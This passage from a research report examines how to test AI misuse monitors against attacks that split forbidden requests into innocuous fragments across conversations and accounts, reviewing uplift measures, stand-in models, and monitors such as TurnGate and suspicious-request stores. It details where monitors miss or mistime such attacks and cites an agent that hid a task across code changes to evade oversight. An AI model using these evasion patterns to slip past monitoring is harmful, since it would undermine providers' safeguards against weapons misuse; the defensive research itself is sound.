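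Answers in a model's own words can also reveal differences between models that a quiz misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models either by dropping whole documents or by hiding only the medical words and phrases within them. Both kinds of model scored around chance on two medical exams. But when the models answered health questions in their own words, hiding medical words and phrases reduced correctness at least tenfold, while dropping documents reduced it less.

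It is better to have experts grade written answers to the fragments, using one fixed scale and without knowing which model wrote each answer. The grades should rise on questions where the added knowledge is relevant and stay the same on the rest. This check doesn't measure how much the better answers help an attacker, which requires a separate test.

The stand-in's general ability should stay the same too. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on common sense and 53 subjects outside biology, and separately on harmless biology, where side effects were most likely. Maiwald and colleagues found that restoring performance on viral proteins made their models slightly worse at other proteins. The loss was a small fraction of the gain, but a similar side effect could matter in an assistant that has to follow a long conversation. If the stand-in has become less capable in general, the cheat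 will need more questions, and the monitor will look better than it is.

Refusals need particular care because they can depend on what a model knows. Rathi and Radford took models with different amounts of medical knowledge and gave them all the same training to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had never seen medical phrases refused medical questions twice as often as a model with full medical knowledge. The one trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. A developer therefore can't assume that the present model's refusals will carry over to a stand-in with more knowledge.

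On requests unrelated to the added knowledge, the stand-in should refuse as often as the present model does. Nobody knows how often the future model will refuse the fragments, so the developer can test a few plausible rates, including the present model's rate and a stricter one, and see whether the conclusion about the monitor holds. The developer should also check how many matched benign requests the stand-in refuses.

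The monitor must not be able to recognize the stand-in by its style. Slocum and colleagues found that, without precautions in training, their models brought up the implanted fact too often when answering unrelated questions. If a stand-in mentions velm when asked about pancakes, the monitor gets a clue that it wouldn't get from the real future model. Answers copied too closely from a document store could also provide such a clue.

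To test for this, the developer can collect both models' answers to questions unrelated to the added knowledge and ask a judge to guess which model wrote each. If their styles match, the judge should be right about half the time. The stand-in's answers to the fragments should be richer, and it is legitimate for the monitor to use that difference. The developer should also run the monitor on honest customers' conversations with each model. If the false-positive rate on unrelated conversations rises from 0.1% to 0.4% with the stand-in, the monitor is probably reacting to the stand-in's style.

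### Which way the gaps push the result

Suppose the cheat's cream has sunk again. She describes her kitchen, and next year's assistant works out that the fridge is too warm. A stand-in given reference documents lists only general causes, so she has to ask three more questions to find the right one. Each question gives the monitor more evidence against her. If the stand-in is worse at troubleshooting than the model it represents, the test will therefore overstate how well the monitor works.

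A stand-in that lacks planning skill has the same effect, because its answers are less likely to cover what the cheat will need next before she asks. This bias is smaller if she has a capable model of her own, which can plan for her and fill in gaps between the answers.

Other gaps between the stand-in and the future model make the monitor look worse than it is. The future model may refuse fragments that the stand-in answers. The developer may also have chosen the stand-in's documents with the test's tasks in mind. For example, the stand-in may have been given exactly the twelve pages needed for the forbidden cake, while next year's assistant will have more general knowledge of baking. One precaution is to have one person choose the documents before another writes the tasks, and to keep the two from discussing their work.

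We have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, but knowing their direction helps in interpreting a result. If cheats get past the monitor with a stand-in that is bad at troubleshooting, refuses at least as often as the future model is likely to, and has documents chosen without seeing the tasks, the developer should take the failure seriously. If the monitor catches them even when the stand-in never refuses and has had every relevant page, the result is fairly reassuring about a model that knows more, but much less so about one that reasons better. Comparing models of several strengths can help in judging the effect of better reasoning.

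### Keeping the stand-in contained

A good stand-in for work in a real and dangerous domain is itself dangerous. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company kept the deliberately worsened versions of gpt-oss internal and had its Safety Advisory Group review the testing. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in outline. For *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of how defences against harmful fine-tuning wear away, researchers wrote no new harmful examples, reported only aggregate scores and released none of the altered models. O'Brien and colleagues did release their models, which were weaker than others already available, but withheld the documents they had filtered out.

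They had good reason to guard the documents. If fine-tuning costs $50 or $80, a thief who has the right text hardly needs the finished model. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 to produce the family of datasets and tests they drew on, and they expect attackers to find good data harder to obtain than computing power. A developer that locks up the stand-in's weights but leaves its training text on a shared drive has probably protected the less important of the two.

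Roland and colleagues apply the security principle of least privilege to model knowledge, so that each user gets only the access a task requires. For a stand-in, this would mean that only a few named engineers can reach the weights and documents, while testers can only send questions through an interface with a daily limit. The people who run the monitor need access to the exchanges but not to the model. A document store makes it easier to divide access this way, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers could open stores of sensitive knowledge only to trusted users.

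The developer should log who uses the stand-in and what they ask, both to detect theft and to settle disputes about the test. But the log of a successful attack contains all the fragments with their answers, often in order, so it may be more useful to a thief than the model is. The log therefore needs the same restrictions as the weights. The developer also has to keep it until the reviewers have finished searching it, rather than wiping everything after the last attack.

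The developer is more likely to keep to a deletion date if it agrees on the date before the test, because afterwards someone will usually want to run another experiment. The developer must delete the weights, the versions saved during training, the documents, the logs and any backups. It can keep the grades, the flags and the monitor's settings so that others can check the calculations. If the stand-in uses a document store, there is less to delete because the underlying model never changed. After the deletion, nobody can repeat the attacks without rebuilding the stand-in.

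Testers will remember what they learned even after deletion. If the claim is about amateurs, the most faithful test would recruit amateurs and see whether they can obtain dangerous knowledge, but those who succeed will then have that knowledge. Experts who already know the material learn less that is dangerous, but they ask better questions than an amateur would.

An invented domain mostly removes this problem, because a tester who learns to make a forbidden velm cake can't hurt anyone with it. The organisers can recruit members of the public, share the records with outside researchers and publish the whole test. An invented domain is the better choice for any developer that can't keep a dangerous model secure. It is also better for studying how a monitor combines evidence from several conversations, or how many accounts an attacker needs, since those questions depend less on the subject.

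A real but harmless subject lies somewhere between the two. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a substitute for dangerous knowledge, as did Glarou and Jaggi. Medical facts fit together in complicated ways, and people ask about medicine every day, so testers wouldn't need to invent the honest customers. But the cheat can look things up elsewhere, which makes uplift harder to measure.

A developer still needs to test in a real dangerous domain to find out whether the monitor detects the danger it is meant to stop. The developer could run most of its attacks in an invented domain, fix the faults it finds there, and then have a small cleared team make a few runs in the real one.

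## Choosing tasks and measuring the help in each fragment

Once the organisers have a stand-in, they have to choose a task for the cheat to attempt with it. Copying last year's cake is a useful task only if her own mediocre recipe program can't tell her how, the contest's assistant refuses when she asks for the recipe directly, and a helpful-only version of the assistant could explain it. If her own program were good enough, a copied cake wouldn't show that the assistant had helped. If the assistant answered the direct question, she would have no reason to split it. If even the helpful-only version didn't know the recipe, she would fail whether or not the monitor caught her, so the monitor would seem more effective than it was.

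Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues designed *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses*, a procedure for generating test questions in biology and cybersecurity, to meet the same three conditions. The existing collections they examined did not meet them. Most models, including weak ones, scored above 80% on the relevant parts of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, once a simple trick had got past their refusals, so an attacker would gain little there from a stronger model. WMDP, a multiple-choice quiz on knowledge related to weapons, was unsuitable because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing.

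A task must also be divisible into parts. Glukhov and colleagues found that some WMDP questions ask for a single fact, and that their attacking model sometimes repeated such a question instead of splitting it. A question about how many grams of sugar went into last year's cake would have the same problem.

A comparison with a stand-in also needs tasks that leave room for improvement. If this year's assistant, with its refusals removed, can already explain every cake in the test perfectly, the stand-in's added knowledge will seem to make no difference. The organisers should include some cakes that this year's assistant can only partly explain.

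### From 4,800 questions to 50

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more harmful, then filtered the results.

| Step | Biology questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writes candidates | 4,800 |
| Three strong models agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| A guarded model refuses | 1,227 |
| Weak models usually fail | 50 |

The three strong models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, were all willing to answer. The guarded model was Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, had to get a question wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% or less of the candidates survived. The exact rate is unclear because the paper's appendix describes three rounds of generation that add up to 7,500 candidates, not 4,800. The same procedure produced 15 cybersecurity questions.

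Some evidence suggests that the biology questions measure what they should. Across ten models, scores on them had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's own biology questions.

The answer key is less certain, because the researchers treated agreement between the three strong models as a proxy for correctness. If the models' errors were independent, three models that were each wrong 20% of the time would all pick the same wrong option on fewer than one in 1,000 questions. But models trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes. The last filter could then concentrate those mistakes, since a weak model that picks the correct option would be marked wrong. If the key were wrong on 1% of the 1,227 questions, and all of those (about 12) survived the last filter, they would make up nearly a quarter of the final 50. The high correlation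 doesn't rule this out, because strong models that share a mistake would score well on a question where the key contains that mistake.

Requiring agreement also removes questions that only one of the three models could answer, which may be the ones most likely to distinguish a current model from a stronger one.

Multiple-choice questions make the attacker's job easier than it would be in real life. The attacker only has to recognise the right recipe among four, and random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. A real attacker has no list that includes the right answer, and choosing a correct option is much easier than carrying out a procedure.

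Fifty questions is also a small sample. If an attacker's true success rate is 45% and a test asks each of 50 questions once, the result could easily fall between 31% and 59%. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues ran most attacks five times, which gives a steadier figure for those 50 questions but can't show how the attacker would do on another 50.

Sun and colleagues avoid multiple choice and an answer key by using programming tasks, where a computer can check whether the result works. They started with 500 invented tasks and used nine to develop their procedure. For each of the other 491, two commercial models had to refuse the direct request, and the attacker's local model, which did not refuse requests, had to fail at the task on its own. The local model then split the task into two to six requests, and the protected model answered each one separately. Every answer had to pass its own tests,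 and the assembled program had to pass a final test. Of the 262 tasks that qualified, only 91 had at least ten matched benign requests for every fragment, and those 91 became the main test set.

This selection suits a test of monitors, because the researchers know that every attack works when nothing blocks it. It is a poor fit for a test of added knowledge, because it leaves out the other 229 tasks, where an answer or the assembled program didn't work, and a stronger model might have completed some of them. A developer with a stand-in should keep those tasks.

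### Calculating uplift

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues define uplift on a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the protected model's help, and r_weak is the share the attacker's weak model completes alone.

A later revision of their paper includes GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. When Qwen2.5-7B split the questions, sent GPT-5 the fragments and combined the answers, the success rate was 45.3%. By the formula, the uplift is about 20 points, because the attacker's alternative is the weak model, which scores close to the guessing rate of 25%. Subtracting GPT-5's direct score instead would overstate the uplift as 44 points, since that score is far below the guessing rate because refusals count as wrong answers.

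Splitting a question might help the weak model even without GPT-5, by making it work in steps. The researchers checked this by having Qwen2.5-7B answer its own fragments. It scored between 28% and 33%, depending on how many fragments it used, so most of the 20 points came from GPT-5's answers.

The baseline needs fresh runs after the filtering, because reusing the filtering runs would overstate the uplift. A model that guesses at random among four options will fail at least four of five runs on 63% of questions, and a model that gets a question right half the time will fail that often on 19% of such questions. Some questions therefore pass the filter by luck, and the weak model will do better on them in new runs.

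Uplift also depends heavily on which model the attacker already has. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that anyone can download, scored 73% on the biology questions with or without GPT-5's help. A Qwen3 model had also helped to set the answer key, which may have inflated its score. For Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-5's help raised the score from 68% to 78%. If the attacker has either of these models, the questions no longer meet the condition that the attacker's own model fails them.

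Llama 3.1 405B's score rose much more, from 34% to 71%, but partly because Llama refused some of the questions when working alone. An attacker would use a version without refusals, so GPT-5 would add less than 37 points.

### Why a comparison of existing models is not enough

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on seven protected models, using Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker's model. Their results might seem to show how an attacker's success depends on the protected model's knowledge.

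| Protected model | Correct when asked directly | Correct through split requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 45.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 41.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.8% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 79.3% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 82.0% |

Differences in how often the models refuse explain the last column better than differences in their knowledge of biology, since o3-mini scores far higher than the larger o3, and GPT-5 scores lower than both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42% of the fragments, and GPT-5 answered less than half. The models that answered more of the direct questions also tended to give the attacker more help through fragments.

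Refusals can hide a large difference in knowledge. An assistant that knows the answers to 90% of the cheat's questions but refuses half of them at random gives her as many useful answers as one that knows 45% and refuses none.

The closest evidence that more capable models give more help with harmless questions comes from *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026). It found that a weaker model gained more from the answers of each newer model in a family, even though all the questions were about the same harmless chemistry. This fits the central hypothesis, but the wording of the questions may have changed from one model to the next, and newer models differ from older ones in more than knowledge.

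### What several answers reveal together

Counting completed tasks misses progress that stops short of success. Glukhov and colleagues' leakage measure includes it. Let p be the probability that the attacker gives to the forbidden answer before asking anything, and q the probability after reading the protected model's answers. Then

leakage = q log(q / p).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

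Multiplying by q keeps the measure from exaggerating small gains. The logarithm alone gives the same value for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. With the factor q, the first counts as a leak of about 2.9 bits and the second as about 0.03. The measure also counts only confidence in the forbidden answer. If the assistant convinces the cheat of something false, her beliefs change but the organisers lose nothing.

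Suppose the cheat knows that last year's winner flavoured the cake with almond, coffee, orange or rum, and thinks each equally likely. The right answer is almond, so p is 0.25. She also remembers that the cake was baked in a very hot oven and had pure white cream. She asks which of the four flavourings can stand a hot oven, and the assistant says almond and coffee. Taken alone, this answer raises the probability of almond to 0.5, so the leakage is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.5 bits. In another conversation, she asks which of the four leave cream white, and the assistant says almond and orange. Taken alone, that answer also leaks 0.5 bits.

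Together, the two answers leave only almond. Now q is 1, so the leakage is 1 × log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2 bits, twice the sum of the two separate leakages. If the second answer had been almond and coffee again, she would have learned nothing new, and the total would have stayed at 0.5 bits.

The leakage from k answers is at most kε, where ε is the most that any one answer can leak to any attacker under consideration, including one who already has the other answers. Once the cheat has narrowed the choice to almond and coffee, the answer about cream raises her chance of picking the right one from 0.5 to 1, which leaks 1 bit. With ε at 1, the bound for two answers is 2 bits, exactly what she obtained. A tester who tried each answer only on someone with no other information would have set ε at 0.5 and wrongly concluded that two answers could leak no more than 1 bit.

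Glukhov and colleagues took p and q from the probabilities that their attacking model gave to the options in WMDP questions. They allowed the attacking model six questions to the protected model, and left out cases where it already gave one option a probability close to 1. This works well when the forbidden answer is one of four options, but a cake recipe has thousands of acceptable versions. The general definition adds up the leakage over all of them, and no tester could list them all. A model's probabilities may also be a poor guide to what an attacker could do. The measure is probably most useful in an invented domain, where the organisers know every fact about velm flour and can ask the attacking model about each one before and after it questions the protected model.

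### Changing only the answering model

To find out whether a more knowledgeable model gives more help with each fragment, a developer can give this year's assistant and the stand-in the same fragments and have them refuse the same ones. The cheat, or a tester playing that role, splits each task once, before either model has answered anything. Both models then answer in fresh conversations, with the same instructions and length limit.

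Refusals are harder to hold fixed. One solution is to have helpful-only versions of both models answer every fragment. The developer then deletes from both sets the answers to any fragments that this year's protected assistant refused. For example, if it refused the question about gelatine, the cheat gets no answer about gelatine from the stand-in either. To represent a stricter future model, the developer can repeat the calculation with a longer list of refused fragments, without querying the models again.

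The same model combines the answers each time. As baselines, it also attempts each task alone and with fragments it has answered itself. If the developer has correct reference answers, the model's success rate with those gives a useful upper limit. If it fails even with correct answers, the combining model is the obstacle, and a better answering model can't help much.

Experts grade the answers blind and on one fixed scale, as they did when checking the stand-in, but this time they grade how much each answer would help someone trying to complete the task. Different experts should grade the assembled result, because anyone who has just read five excellent answers may expect the result to be excellent too.

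Fixed fragments will probably understate the advantage of a better assistant. Someone misusing the assistant would ask broader questions if they knew how capable it was, so tests of the monitor let testers plan their own fragments. A developer can also have testers write one set of fragments after practising with this year's assistant and another after practising with the stand-in, then give both sets to both models. Comparing the results shows how much of the advantage comes from better answers and how much from better questions.

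The developer can use the same answers to test whether the cheat needs fewer fragments. The combining model tries all 31 combinations of the five answers, from single answers to the full set, and the developer records the smallest one that completes the task. If the smallest combination usually has four answers when they come from this year's assistant but three when they come from the stand-in, that directly supports the second step of the hypothesis. The cheat may need more fragments than this minimum, because they wouldn't know in advance which questions to ask.

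Using the same tasks for both models also reduces the number of tasks needed. Suppose the stand-in raises the success rate from 45% to 55%. With separate tasks for each model, a developer would need about 390 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. About 150 shared tasks are enough if the two models' outcomes differ on a fifth of them.

Even so, 150 tasks with five fragments each produce 1,500 single answers and 300 assembled results. Grading them at ten minutes each would take 300 hours of expert time, not counting the smaller combinations. Most developers will want an automatic grader for most of the grading.

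Kaunismaa and colleagues tested two such graders against experts on 120 pairs of answers about dangerous chemistry. One grader counted technical keywords, and the other used a language model to compare each answer with reference answers, one stage of the procedure at a time. The comparison grader picked the same answer as the experts 88% of the time. The keyword counter did so 75% of the time, barely better than always choosing the longer answer, which matched the experts 72% of the time. When the researchers planted mistakes in good answers, the comparison grader lowered the score for 51% of the mistakes and the keyword counter for 10.5%.

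Even the better grader missed half the planted mistakes, which is a serious weakness when one wrong temperature can ruin the result. Experts should check a random sample of the grades, and the developer should plant mistakes in both models' answers to see whether the grader finds them equally well in both.

Another fault of the keyword list was that Kaunismaa and colleagues drew it from a strong model's answers. Published, expert-checked procedures for harmless chemicals scored about as low on it as a weak model's attempts. If the organisers drew their list from the answers of this year's assistant, they would penalise a stand-in that found a better way to make the cake.

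### Why the gains may not add up

A developer who adds up the grades of the single answers instead of grading the assembled results may overestimate or underestimate the total help.

In Sun and colleagues' tasks, the attacker needs an answer to every part. Suppose the cheat needs five answers, and each is independently good enough 80% of the time. She succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the stand-in raises one of the five to 90%, her chance rises by about 4 points. Five such gains would add up to about 20 points, but raising all five to 90% brings her chance to 59%, a gain of 26 points.

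One difficult fragment can cancel most of the benefit. If four answers are good enough 80% of the time and the fifth only 20%, a user who needs all five succeeds about 8% of the time. Perfect answers to the four easier questions would raise that only to 20%, even though the average grade would look excellent.

Richer answers also overlap. The stand-in may mention gelatine when she asks about cream and again when she asks about glaze, and an expert who reads the two answers separately will credit it twice. The answers can also conflict, because each comes from a separate conversation without access to the others. For example, the cream in one may need a firmer sponge than the other describes. The cheat's own program may already be able to provide some of what the stand-in adds, or may be too weak to use it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that on questions GPT-4.1 was willing to answer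 directly, splitting them made the final answers worse, so splitting loses something useful.

To see where the gain comes from, the developer can start with all five answers from this year's assistant, replace one at a time with the stand-in's, and then replace all five together. If the separate gains add up to much less than the joint gain, the answers depend on one another, and grades for single answers will understate the danger. If one replacement accounts for nearly all of the joint gain, the stand-in's other four answers add little on this task, and the developer should first check whether the monitor notices that one fragment.

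## Testing monitoring of a conversation and of one account

When the cheat asks all her questions in one chat, the contest's monitor can read them together. It may still fail to connect them, or connect them only after she has the last answer she needs. A test of conversation-level monitoring has to distinguish these two failures, because a monitor can be very good at telling attacks from harmless conversations and still flag the attacks too late.

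### Judging a conversation as it grows

A sequential monitor scores how suspicious a conversation is after each new question, based on all the questions so far. Suppose the cheat asks about sponge, cream, glaze and the marzipan roses on last year's cake, and the scores after each question are 2, 3, 5 and 8 out of 10. With a threshold of 7, the monitor flags her at the fourth question. A stateless monitor might have given each question a 2.

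Rereading the whole conversation at each message is expensive. In a conversation of 30 messages, a monitor that does this reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages, while a stateless monitor reads 30. Providers therefore want to know whether a small, cheap model can do the monitoring.

Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of this kind of monitor. They took harmful tasks for AI agents, split each into steps that looked harmless, and marked the step at which the harmful goal became achievable. Their monitor was a language model with a short instruction. It received a list of the user's requests and the agent's tool outputs so far, but not the agent's replies, and returned the probability that the list was malicious. Any flag at or before the marked step counted as a success. This rule favours monitors that flag early, since one that flagged every conversation at the first message would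 catch every attack, and only its false-positive rate would show the problem.

Pramod and colleagues reused these tasks to compare sequential and stateless monitors built on nine different models. They measured AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a monitor scores a random attack higher than a random harmless conversation, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1. Reading the whole history raised AUC for every model, by between 0.033 and 0.089. Even the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, reached 0.94. This is good evidence that history helps and that small models can use it, at least on these tasks.

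### Reading the answer before the user does

Yueh-Han and colleagues' monitor would give the cheat's question about cream the same score whether the assistant told her to chill the bowl or gave her half the winning recipe. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a monitor that can distinguish these two answers. It reads the conversation so far and the assistant's next answer before it is sent, then allows or blocks that answer.

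The monitor is supposed to block at the closure turn, the first turn at which the answer would leave the user with enough information to do the harm. If the cheat needs to know about sponge, cream and glaze, and asks about them in that order, the closure turn is the third. If the assistant's answer about cream also covers the glaze, it is the second. The closure turn is useful for comparing this year's assistant with a stand-in because it depends on what the answers contain as well as on what she asks.

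To train and test the monitor, Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker explore many possible conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, changing course when an approach failed. The resulting 16,000 conversations include benign ones with similar topics and vocabulary. The researchers used the conversations to train TurnGate, a model with 4 billion parameters, rewarding it for blocking at the closure turn and penalising it for blocking too early, too late or in a benign conversation. They then compared TurnGate with other monitors.

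| Monitor | Attacks stopped by the closure turn | Attacks stopped exactly at it | Benign conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 82% | 41% | 17% |
| Sequential monitor using GPT-5.2 | 59% | 29% | 35% |
| Sequential monitor using Qwen3-4B | 17% | 8% | 10% |
| Llama Guard | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

TurnGate beat a prompted GPT-5.2 on every measure, though part of its lead probably comes from training on conversations like those in the test. Blocking one benign conversation in six would still be far too much for a service where attackers are rare. The benign conversations may also have been easier to recognise than real ones. In one of them, the user discusses drug trafficking as a sociological topic, using some of an attacker's vocabulary but not asking for the same help. It would be harder to avoid blocking an honest chemist who needed the same information as the attacker.

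The sequential monitors did much worse here than in the experiments by Pramod and colleagues. The two studies used different models and instructions. Pramod and colleagues also used fixed attacks, with ordinary multi-step tasks as the harmless conversations, while Shen and colleagues used an adaptive attacker and harmless conversations on similar topics. A developer who tests only the easier combination could greatly overestimate how well a monitor works.

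Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, missed nearly all the attacks. Such classifiers also do badly on *PreAct-Bench*, where monitors see only the steps before an agent's first openly unethical act. Three sizes of a similar classifier, Qwen3Guard, had average F1 scores between 0.18 and 0.26, compared with 0.91 for people. Flagging every record would have scored 0.67, since half of them were unethical. But when Pramod and colleagues gave a later version of Llama Guard the whole history and used its probabilities instead of its verdicts, its AUC on split requests was 0.91. A classifier may therefore rank conversations well even if its built-in threshold lets almost all attacks through.

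Checking an answer before delivery makes the user wait. *THRD* (2026) proposes a defence that evaluates some answers after the user has received them, for example when the risk is moderate or the conversation is at a late stage, and uses the result at the next turn. The paper argues that one partly helpful answer rarely completes a harmful task. That is plausible if the cheat needs eight answers, because the monitor can act on any of the first seven before she gets the eighth. If she needs only two, the monitor can act only on the first. A delay of one turn therefore matters more as the assistant's answers become more complete.

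### Catching an attack at the right moment

Pramod and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure both whether and when a monitor flags an attack. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Of these, 1,164 show split requests, half of them with ordinary requests mixed in, and 583 show benign tasks. The rest are copies of attacks in which the agent refuses partway through, and cases in which an outsider plants instructions for the agent to find. In all the split-request transcripts, the model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and simulated the results of the agent's actions.

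Each attack has a harm window, which runs from when the agent first commits to a harmful action until it achieves the attacker's overall goal. Suppose the contest's assistant can also use a computer. The cheat has it read about past contests, then asks for last year's recipe from the winner's private folder. At message 18 the assistant agrees to open the folder, and at message 30 it enters a copied design in her name. A first flag at message 5 is early, one at message 20 is timely, and one at message 35 is too late. The median window for split requests was ten messages, in transcripts that averaged 30 or more.

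Another language model, Claude Opus 5, marked where each window began. When a model from a different developer repeated the work on 40 transcripts, it chose the same starting message in 27. The timing results therefore depend partly on disputable judgements about when preparation becomes harm.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Most gave each message they judged a score from 1 to 10, and the threshold could flag at most 10% of benign transcripts. Four of the monitors, all using Gemma 4, show how the results can differ.

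| What the monitor judges | AUC | Attacks flagged | First flag in the window, best threshold | First flag in the window, threshold set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| The intent behind the whole history | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| The agent's latest action, given the history | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Quotes that another call picks from the history | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 38% |

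The monitor of intent has the highest AUC but the worst timing, because AUC uses only the highest score in each transcript, regardless of when it occurs. If a monitor gives an attack a 9 at message 5 and never gives a benign transcript more than a 4, it separates the two perfectly, even though the harm window doesn't open until message 18. Nearly all the timing errors were early flags. With the threshold set beforehand, the monitor of intent first flagged 89% of attacks before the window and 1% after it.

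Many of these early flags would be useful to a provider. The monitor of intent also scores users' messages, and it often flagged the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its share of timely flags rose from 17% to 41%. They also examined 21 flags from three monitors that came more than one message early. Two were on steps that were already harmful, 18 were on preparation such as drafting a fraudulent message, and one was unjustified.

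Flagging weapons misuse early is good if the monitor wouldn't also flag an honest user at the same point. The benchmark can't measure this, because its benign tasks have the same general structure as the attacks but don't necessarily involve requests for the same help. A developer can measure it by adding benign requests that match the attacks and checking how often the monitor flags them at each stage.

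The last two columns of the table differ because the second-to-last uses whichever threshold gave the best timing on the test, whereas a provider has to choose its threshold in advance. Across 500 random choices of benign transcripts for setting the threshold, the monitor that read single messages averaged 33% timely flags and the one that judged actions averaged 26%, which reverses their order. Recall, the share of attacks flagged at any point, barely changed. Detection before completion is therefore more sensitive than recall to the choice of threshold. This is another reason to fix the threshold before testing a stand-in.

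A limit of 10% false flags is also very loose. Pramod and colleagues tested their three main monitors against two kinds of attack, and when they lowered the limit to 2% of benign transcripts, five of the six combinations had no usable threshold. The monitors had given the maximum score to so many benign transcripts that even the strictest threshold flagged more than 2% of them. A monitor with a high AUC can therefore still be unusable for a provider that needs a low rate of false flags.

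### Remembering an account's most suspicious requests

If the cheat spreads her questions over several chats, the provider has to judge her whole account. It could run a sequential monitor on everything she has asked, but a long history may not fit into the monitor's input. More history also doesn't always help. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that simply received more history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicious changes caught it.

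Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested two ways of keeping a shorter record. A rolling window contains the user's most recent requests, fewer than 100 of them. Their alternative, a store, contains up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, regardless of when she sent them. One classifier scores each request alone, and the scores determine which requests enter the store. A second classifier reads the stored requests, starting with the most suspicious, and classifies the user as harmful or not. If it classifies her as harmful, the provider denies all her later requests.

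Suppose the cheat also uses the assistant to plan her family's meals. Of her 400 questions, eight are about last year's cake, spread evenly through the history. A window of 30 questions contains 30/400 × 8 = 0.6 cake questions on average, so the monitor rarely gets two in the same window. A store of 30 contains all eight if the first classifier ranks them among her 30 most suspicious questions. But if the classifier can't distinguish cake questions from dinner questions, the store is no better than a random sample and also contains 0.6 cake questions on average.

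The first classifier is therefore critical. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, which had an AUC of only 0.60 on single fragments. Training it on a fifth of the harmful and benign fragments raised the AUC to 0.76. This favoured the provider, which wouldn't normally have examples from the attacker it hopes to catch.

They then simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. A benign user's history contained only fragments of questions that leading models readily answer, while a harmful user's history also contained fragments of questions that those models refuse. When the trained Llama Guard judged users from the store, AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model gained more, probably because it was better at finding a pattern across several requests.

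The starting figure of 0.76 matches the trained classifier's score on single fragments, so the gains may come from remembering earlier requests at all, rather than from using a store instead of a window. There is separate evidence that the store is better. The rolling window did well when about half of a harmful user's requests were harmful but failed when only a small minority were, while the store still gave useful results. Unrelated traffic still weakened every classifier the researchers tried, and false positives rose considerably.

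Simulated histories are simpler than real ones. The researchers drew the requests at random, so a harmful user's fragments may have come from several unrelated questions, with no plan to detect. A real attacker's requests should fit together better, which could make them easier to catch. But a professional pastry cook's questions also fit together, and tests with the simulated benign users don't show whether the monitor can tell her from the cheat.

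A store can also cause more false positives on old accounts. Suppose 1% of honest questions look suspicious. An honest customer with 400 questions has about four of these, so the other 26 of the 30 places in her store go to obviously harmless ones. After 10,000 questions she has about 100 that look suspicious, enough to fill the store. The second classifier could then flag her because she has been a customer for years. Developers should measure the false-positive rate separately for short and long histories. They could also remove old requests from the store, although this would help an attacker who is willing to wait.

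### What providers run and what researchers have tested

All of these results come from research monitors, not the monitors that major providers use. Pramod and colleagues did not probe any provider's production safeguards. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built their monitor from Llama models that anyone can download, and Shen and colleagues trained their own. Good results for a research monitor show what a provider could achieve with a similar design, but a provider's actual monitor may be better or worse.

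Reports of misuse provide some evidence about what happens in practice. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues cite a threat report about people who used language models to apply for jobs under false identities. The applicants asked for help with ordinary parts of an application, such as cover letters and interview answers. The report shows that investigators can sometimes connect these requests, but it can't show how often they succeed because it leaves out every campaign that nobody noticed.

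Developers usually publish a system card, a report on safety and abilities, with a new model. A card that lists conversation-level or account-level monitoring for biological and chemical misuse shows only that the developer says it has the safeguard. To support a claim that the monitoring stops split requests, the developer would also have to publish results from attacks that used them, because a high block rate for direct requests doesn't show this. The results should include the share of attacks stopped before completion and the false-positive rate per conversation or account. The developer should also state whether the monitor reads the model's answers and, if so, whether it does this before the user receives them.

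### Running the tests again with a stand-in

For a first run with the stand-in, the organisers keep the cheat's questions and the monitor the same and replace only the assistant's answers. They set the threshold using honest conversations with this year's assistant and keep it fixed. They should also save the monitor's score for every message, as Pramod and colleagues did, so they can try other thresholds later without rerunning the monitor.

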